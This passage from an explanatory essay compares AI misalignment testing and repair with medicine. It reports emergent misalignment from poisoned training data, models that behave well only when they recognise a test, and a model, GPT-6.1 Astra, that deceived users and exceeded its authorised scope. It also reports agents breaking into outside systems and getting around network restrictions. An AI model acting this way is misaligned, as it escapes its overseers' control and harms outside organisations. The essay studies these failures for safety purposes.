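Diluting the bad examples with good ones was the least reliable method. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

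The researchers found a larger effect with insecure code. Even when code made up 90 percent of the training data, fewer than 0.4 percent of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers to the same questions in the format of a computer program, 25 percent were misaligned.

A second remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour look as if someone had asked for it, to stop the model from learning to behave that way unasked. Anthropic has used the method to train its own models. In the Hitler experiment, it usually suppressed the persona, but when the researchers gave the model the same instruction again, it almost always claimed to be Hitler. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, brought the persona back in some copies of the model.

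The third remedy is retraining on good examples, as Wang and colleagues had done. It worked best, and it is the only one of the three that treats a model that is already misaligned. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the request resembled a coding task, 0.41 percent of answers were misaligned, or about ten out of 2,400 (100 answers to each of eight questions from three trained models).

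Retraining therefore removed most of the fault rather than just hiding it, but the remainder could matter in a product with many users. At the same rate, a million similar requests would produce about 4,000 misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. They still consider all three remedies useful, as long as developers know that a clean test result doesn't prove a cure.

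Doctors know that HIV also persists under treatment because it returns when patients stop taking their drugs. A developer can test for a relapse with cues from the bad training data, but has to know which data were bad, and that may be the hardest part when the training set has billions of documents.

### Tests that a model may recognise

Amodei says that testing a model for deception by talking to it is like asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may reveal something, but they aren't reliable. Diagnosing tuberculosis doesn't have this problem, because the bacterium can become resistant to a drug but can't recognise a microscope and hide from it.

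Using several tests helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three tests misses one misaligned model in ten. If the misses are independent, only one misaligned model in a thousand will get past all three. But if every test misses the same models, because those models recognise all three tests and behave well during them, the combination will still miss one in ten. Combinations of HIV drugs have the same weakness when a single mutation makes the virus resistant to more than one of them.

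The tests should therefore be as different as possible. A developer could question the model, examine its internal activity, and compare its account of a task with an automatic log of what it did. The third method may work well for faults like those of GPT-6.1 Astra, since the log makes a false report about an action easy to expose. But it would not reveal a plan that the model has not yet acted on.

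False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 10 of 200 models have a serious hidden fault, and a test catches 90 percent of the faulty models but also flags 10 percent of the sound ones. It will flag nine faulty models and 19 sound ones, so about two thirds of the alarms will be false. A blood bank can discard every suspect donation, but discarding a leading AI model costs its developer far more, and a developer who wants to release the model can correctly point out that the alarm is probably false. The remedy is a second, more specific test, which HIV laboratories used, but nobody has one for hidden aims yet.

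### Are faulty systems used in the meantime?

A developer can withdraw a model, an option doctors don't have with a patient. The closest medical parallel is a contaminated product, because its supplier decides whether to keep selling it. Cutter, for example, kept selling its unheated clotting factor.

OpenAI made the opposite choice with GPT-6.1 Astra and reportedly cancelled its release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the problem and use reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the behaviour developers want.

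The decision had a commercial cost, as it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, launched a new model the same day.

This is evidence against the third premise, but it is only one case, and the fault was obvious. A system that can take actions without permission is also hard to sell, so OpenAI's commercial interest partly aligned with its caution. A fault that harmed outsiders but left customers satisfied would be a harder test, as would a weaker warning sign, such as unusual internal activity in a model that behaved perfectly.

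A model withheld from the public can still do harm, because its developers have to run it to find out whether it is safe. Engadget reported that during testing, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and into Australia's public health insurance system. Testing therefore needs safeguards of its own.

OpenAI paused training, testing and other tool-using work with its most capable models after another agent got around its network restrictions, Digital Trends reports. The training was still paused when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Asianet Newsable. In an earlier report, OpenAI had written that the industry could not responsibly keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, because it had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough.

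Models already on the market are a harder problem. In tests, OpenAI found more deceptive behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra than in its predecessor, which implies that the earlier model had some too. If developers compare each model with the last one, they may accept a level of misalignment only because users are used to it.

Safety also trades off against usefulness. Digital Trends describes OpenAI's efforts to cure "model laziness", in which a model gives up before finishing a task. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often, but it was also more likely to push past limits. Jain said it was difficult to find the right balance. A model that asks permission at every step may be safe, but customers will want one that asks less often. Ehrlich had to find a dose that killed the parasite without poisoning the patient, and a repair for an AI model similarly has to make the model safer while keeping it useful.

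### What developers can do before there is a repair

HIV testing became much more useful once doctors could prevent pneumonia, years before they could control the virus. The nearest equivalent in AI is limiting what a misaligned system can do. Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI has introduced monitoring software meant to flag unusual behaviour by its agents within 15 minutes. Such monitoring might stop a slow intrusion, but hundreds of agents working at once can do a lot in 15 minutes.

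Developers can also take away a model's access to the internet or to particular tools. Like risk-reducing surgery, this gives up something useful to prevent a harm that might never have occurred. But it can be reversed, unlike surgery, so developers have less reason to wait for certainty.

A pause could give researchers time to find a repair. Amodei thought that democratic countries with a one- or two-year lead over their rivals could spend part of it on making interpretability work. Of the 18 diseases and inherited risks compared earlier, seven had a treatment with at least partial benefit within two years of the test, although for two of them the evidence came from a single patient. Only two were under control that soon, both through operations that surgeons already knew how to perform.

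These figures suggest what a pause could achieve, though they are not odds for AI. A pause would help most if a repair already existed and developers only had to adapt and test it. The results from Wang, Chen and their colleagues give some hope that this will be the case for faults that tests can measure. A two-year pause would be much less likely to produce an entirely new method.

A pause by one company also does little if others carry on, which was Yudkowsky's objection to relying on diagnosis. In 2025 Amodei doubted that even companies in democratic countries would slow down together without compelling evidence of danger, because AI is worth so much money. By September 2026 he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, were publicly calling for a slower pace.

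The comparison with medicine is weakest on whether researchers can learn from failure. Nearly every treatment in the record came after others, such as Koch's tuberculin and AZT on its own, had failed. Patients died, but the researchers survived and learned from their mistakes. Yudkowsky argues that the first serious mistake with a sufficiently capable misaligned system would kill everyone, leaving nobody to try again.

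The incidents of 2026 are partial evidence against Yudkowsky's view. AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into other organisations' systems, and developers had the chance to investigate and tighten their controls. But he also expects some faults to appear only in systems capable enough to be fatal, and failures in weaker systems cannot rule that out. The medical record can't rule it out either, because no disease in it threatened to kill everyone looking for a cure.
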